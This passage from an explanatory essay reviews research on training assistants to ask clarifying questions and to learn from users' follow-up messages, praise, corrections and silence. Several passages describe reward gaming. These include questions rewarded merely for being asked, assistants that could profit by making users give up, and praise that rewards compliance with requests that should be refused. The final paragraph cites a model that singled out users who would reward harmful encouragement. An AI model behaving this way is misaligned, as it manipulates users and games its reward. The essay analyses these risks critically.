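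They propose that raters wait for one more exchange before judging. Each rater answers the assistant's question according to what they had in mind, reads the assistant's final answer, and checks whether it is the one they wanted. The question's score is the share of raters who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score is the share of raters who wanted that answer. If the two scores are equal, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions. Unlike a majority vote, this procedure rewards the assistant for serving people with a less common reading of the request.

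The experiments simulated this labelling instead of using people. The researchers took real Google queries for which several annotators had supplied answers, and created one simulated user for each distinct answer. A language model that could see the expected answer replied to the assistant's question as that user. They then used DPO to train small models on the resulting preferences. As a baseline, they ranked the same candidate questions with a public reward model trained on over 3.8 million ordinary comparisons.

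The table gives results on 1,960 test queries. The score is F1, which is high when a model's answers match those its simulated users expected.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with ordinary labels added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with labels from after the next turn added | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

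Labelling replies after the next turn improved results by 4.4 to 5.6 points over ordinary labels. But every model in the last three rows always asks a question, so the gain comes from better questions rather than better judgement about when to ask. Another version could choose between asking and answering, and asked in somewhat more than half of cases. Its Llama 2 model agreed with human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It was better at answering directly when its answer would be right.

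Asking questions also helped on queries with only one accepted answer, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as evidence that questions help even when nothing is ambiguous. The simulated users may also have given hints. The researchers threw out any user reply that contained the expected answer, but a reply can point to the answer without stating it. In one training example, the query is who wrote the song "Ob-La-Di, Ob-La-Da", and the assistant asks whether the user means the primary composer or the co-writer. A simulated user who expects "John Lennon" says "co-writer". Someone who didn't know who wrote the song couldn't have given that clue. Training on these labels favours questions that draw out such clues, so part of the gain over ordinary labels may not carry over to conversations with people.

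### An average over simulated conversations

Questions with short factual answers need only one extra exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to writing documents, writing code and solving maths problems, where a reply can affect several later messages. For each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation a few times. The reply's reward is the average over these continuations,

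reward = E[S − min(λ·T, 1) + J]

where S measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. T is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and λ is the price of each token, so this term stands for the user's effort. J is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation is. The researchers used three continuations of up to two further exchanges.

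In one of their coding examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes it without asking any questions, and also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model asks about such choices first. The numbers below are invented, except λ, which is set to 0.0005, the value the researchers used for code.

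| First reply | Average success | Average tokens | Judge's rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the function at once | 0.33 | 1,200 | 0.4 | 0.33 − 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.13 |
| Asks about the choices | 0.67 | 800 | 0.8 | 0.67 − 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.07 |

Better code accounts for only 0.34 of the 0.94 difference. The judge's rating accounts for another 0.40, and the judge's instructions are to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A question can therefore raise the reward by leading to a better result or simply by being asked.

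Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on such rewards and tested it with simulated users. The table compares the version trained with DPO on fresh conversations to the original model and to the original model instructed to ask questions.

| Test | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share passing the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
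| Maths: share solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity, as rated by an AI judge | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity improved far more than the quality of the work, as one might expect when training rewards it directly. In maths, the trained model solved eight more problems out of 200 than the model told to ask questions, which could be chance. Still, looking ahead seems to matter. In a separate comparison on documents, applying the reward terms to simulated continuations worked better than applying the same terms only to the immediate reply.

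The trained model also learned to ask more often in general. On questions about short stories, a task it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification in 52.8% of ambiguous cases, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it also asked in 27.7% of clear cases, up from 9.6%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common ambiguity is and how bad each mistake is. If both mistakes are equally bad, the trained model does better only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous. With the losses from the notice example, 0.35 for failing to ask and 0.1 for a needless question, it does better once about one request in eight is ambiguous.

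### Writers who had the answers ready

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. People who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Ratings of the original model fell in later exchanges, while ratings of the trained one rose, so a rating collected after the first reply would have missed part of the difference. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said the trained model had asked for information they had already given.

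The study's rules suited an assistant that asks questions. Before the conversation, participants wrote answers to at least six questions about their plans. They were then told not to paste in all these notes at once, to have at least eight exchanges, and to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. They earned $10 for a conversation that took about 28 minutes on average. The study therefore shows that cooperative people with prepared answers like a model that asks for them. A user in a hurry may not have the answers or may not want to give them.

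The simulated user in training was even more cooperative. Its instructions made it realistic in some ways: it started with vague requests, made occasional mistakes and tried to save effort. But it also stayed on topic and provided the necessary information whenever the assistant asked. And it had the finished document to work from, whereas real writers often discover what they want only by reading a draft.

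In the notice example, asking the question is worth 0.85 only if everyone answers it. If 30% of people leave instead, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.57, and if more than about 37% leave, guessing is better. A simulator that always answers would give 0.85 however many real people left, and training on it would produce an assistant that asks too often. A developer could measure how often users abandon a conversation after a question and make simulated users leave at the same rate. Simulating users who answer wrongly or omit important information, as people did in the Oxford medical trial, would be harder.

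### What people write next

Companies already have millions of real conversations, and using them avoids relying on an unrealistic simulator. People may rephrase the request, point out a mistake, correct it or ask for something missing after a poor reply, and they sometimes say thanks after a good one. They can also explain what was wrong, which they can't do with a thumbs rating.

Researchers disagree about how common this feedback is. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Of all user messages, 26.5% tried the request again with some feedback, 4.8% repeated the same request and 1.3% were praise. Together these make up about 45% of the messages that followed a reply. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025)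 labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in about nine in ten follow-up messages. Their sample was small and included many long conversations, where feedback is more common. The two studies also defined feedback differently, since the Meta classification counted a substantial rewording of the request as a new request, not feedback.

People can agree fairly well on which messages are feedback once they share a definition. Two of the authors reached a kappa of 0.74 when sorting messages into praise, complaint and neither. GPT-4o-mini did much worse when Liu and colleagues had it search whole conversations for feedback. It found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A developer who trains on millions of conversations has to rely on a classifier like this, although newer models would probably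 do better.

A careful reader may also be unsure what a message means. If the assistant explains notice periods at work and the person asks, "Can I do it by email?", they may be satisfied and planning their next step, or they may have expected the first reply to cover this. *UPSHIFT* (2026) uses follow-up messages to adapt a model to individual users. It assumes that corrections on average lead to replies the user likes better, but allows that a given follow-up may move the task forward instead of correcting anything.

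Even clear praise can be an unreliable sign that a reply was good. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. People in Chatbot Arena conversations often praised a model for helping with something it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training on praise alone would reward the model for complying with such requests.

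### Learning from corrections

A developer can use a correction for training by having a model rewrite the original reply to take account of it, then training the assistant to prefer the rewritten version. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had led to complaints, either from the request alone or with the complaint included, and trained two small models to imitate those replies. The table shows how the models trained on replies based on WildChat scored on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 short questions, and WildBench, a benchmark of harder requests from real users.

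| Replies used for training | Vicuna, short | Mistral, short | Vicuna, harder | Mistral, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests already state clearly what the person wants, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes makes it follow such instructions less closely.

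The notice example shows why this could happen. The assistant explains notice periods at work, and the person writes, "No, I meant my flat." The rewritten reply explains how to end a tenancy, and training on it makes the assistant more likely to talk about tenancies when someone asks the same question. If half the people who ask mean their job, the new guess is no better than the old one. The correction shows only what one person meant. A better first reply would have asked whether the person meant their job or their flat, and rewriting the guess doesn't produce that question.

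Jin and colleagues had more success. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its own replies, added a summary of each user's apparent preferences, and trained with DPO. Ten people each compared the two models' replies to 50 messages from other people's conversations, and they preferred the trained model's replies 72.6% of the time. Much of this improvement may not have come from the corrections. In an automatic comparison with ChatGPT's replies, the original model won 32.5% of the time and the trained model 52.0%. A model trained on replies rewritten from scratch, without the corrections, won 46.3%, so the corrections accounted for less than a third of the gain in this test.

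Their results also depended on a reward model, which discarded any rewritten reply that it scored below the original. Without the quality filters, the gain in that test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The rewrites were based on the corrections, but the reward model's scores helped determine which rewrites were used for training, so its biases could affect the result.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dropped both the reward model and the rewriting. They show the assistant the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the reply it had already given. The training signal for word i is

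A = log p(word i | conversation, next message) − log p(word i | conversation)

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier words of the reply. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If a word in the unwanted part had a probability of 0.60 before the complaint and 0.06 with the complaint in view, A is −2.3 and training makes the word less likely. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

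Training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback modestly raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores, from 49.3 to 51.9 on a general test of reply quality and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the score on hard maths and coding requests fell slightly.

### When nobody writes back

Kleine Buening and colleagues started from about 20,000 conversations, some 6,000 of which had only one request and one reply. They left these out because their method needs a next message. A developer who wants to use such conversations has to decide whether the person left because the reply solved the problem or because it was useless.

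Suppose that 60% of replies solve the problem, and that 70% of the people whose problem is solved leave without another word. If 40% of the others also leave silently, 42% of all conversations end in silent success and 16% in silent failure. The success rate is then 72% among silent conversations, compared with 60% overall, so silence is weak evidence of success. If 80% of the others leave silently, perhaps because they have learned that complaining doesn't help, silent failures rise to 32% of all conversations. The success rate among silent conversations falls to 57%, so silence becomes evidence of failure, but nobody could tell this from the recorded conversations.

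Rewarding short conversations has the same weakness, and it also penalises clarifying questions because they add an exchange. CollabLLM's length penalty is safer because the reward also includes task success. Without that term, an assistant could earn a high reward by making people give up early.

A change of subject is nearly as hard to interpret. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, it sometimes made the earlier reply slightly more probable, as mild approval would. A user who gives up on one question and asks another would then reinforce the unhelpful reply.

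When a reader writes nothing back, developers could look for other signs of their reaction. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 online workers as they read replies. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. However, few users would want an assistant to record them through a webcam.

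### Users who are satisfied and wrong

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions. In 127 runs of up to a year, a small model worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In some runs, a second model selected those attempts based on the user's reaction. One version of this second model wrongly classified a reaction as approval when the user was politely giving up, for example by thanking the assistant for trying. Three of the five runs that used this version collapsed after the first night's training.

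The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and treated silence as no information. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the performance of a model trained on true outcomes. Performance then slowly declined. The stricter reading of reactions had removed most of the false lessons, and the remaining examples were sound, but there were too few of them.

Those users were shopping and could see whether they had received what they wanted. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had carried out their request. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. Better interpretation of the messages could not have fixed this problem. The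 test used small models and simulated customers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

Looking further into the conversation helps when the person knows something the assistant doesn't, such as which kind of notice they meant, but not when neither knows that the answer is wrong. If the assistant learns that the question is about a flat and then states the wrong notice period, the person may thank the assistant and leave, and the clarifying question will get credit for a successful conversation. CollabLLM's success term would catch this mistake if someone had supplied the correct period.

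Advice on leaving a job has no reference answer to score it against. Asking about savings and dependants should still improve the advice, because the assistant would otherwise have to guess. But questions can also reveal what the person hopes to hear. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model used background details to identify users who would reward harmful encouragement. An assistant rewarded based on the user's later messages could gather such details by asking for them.
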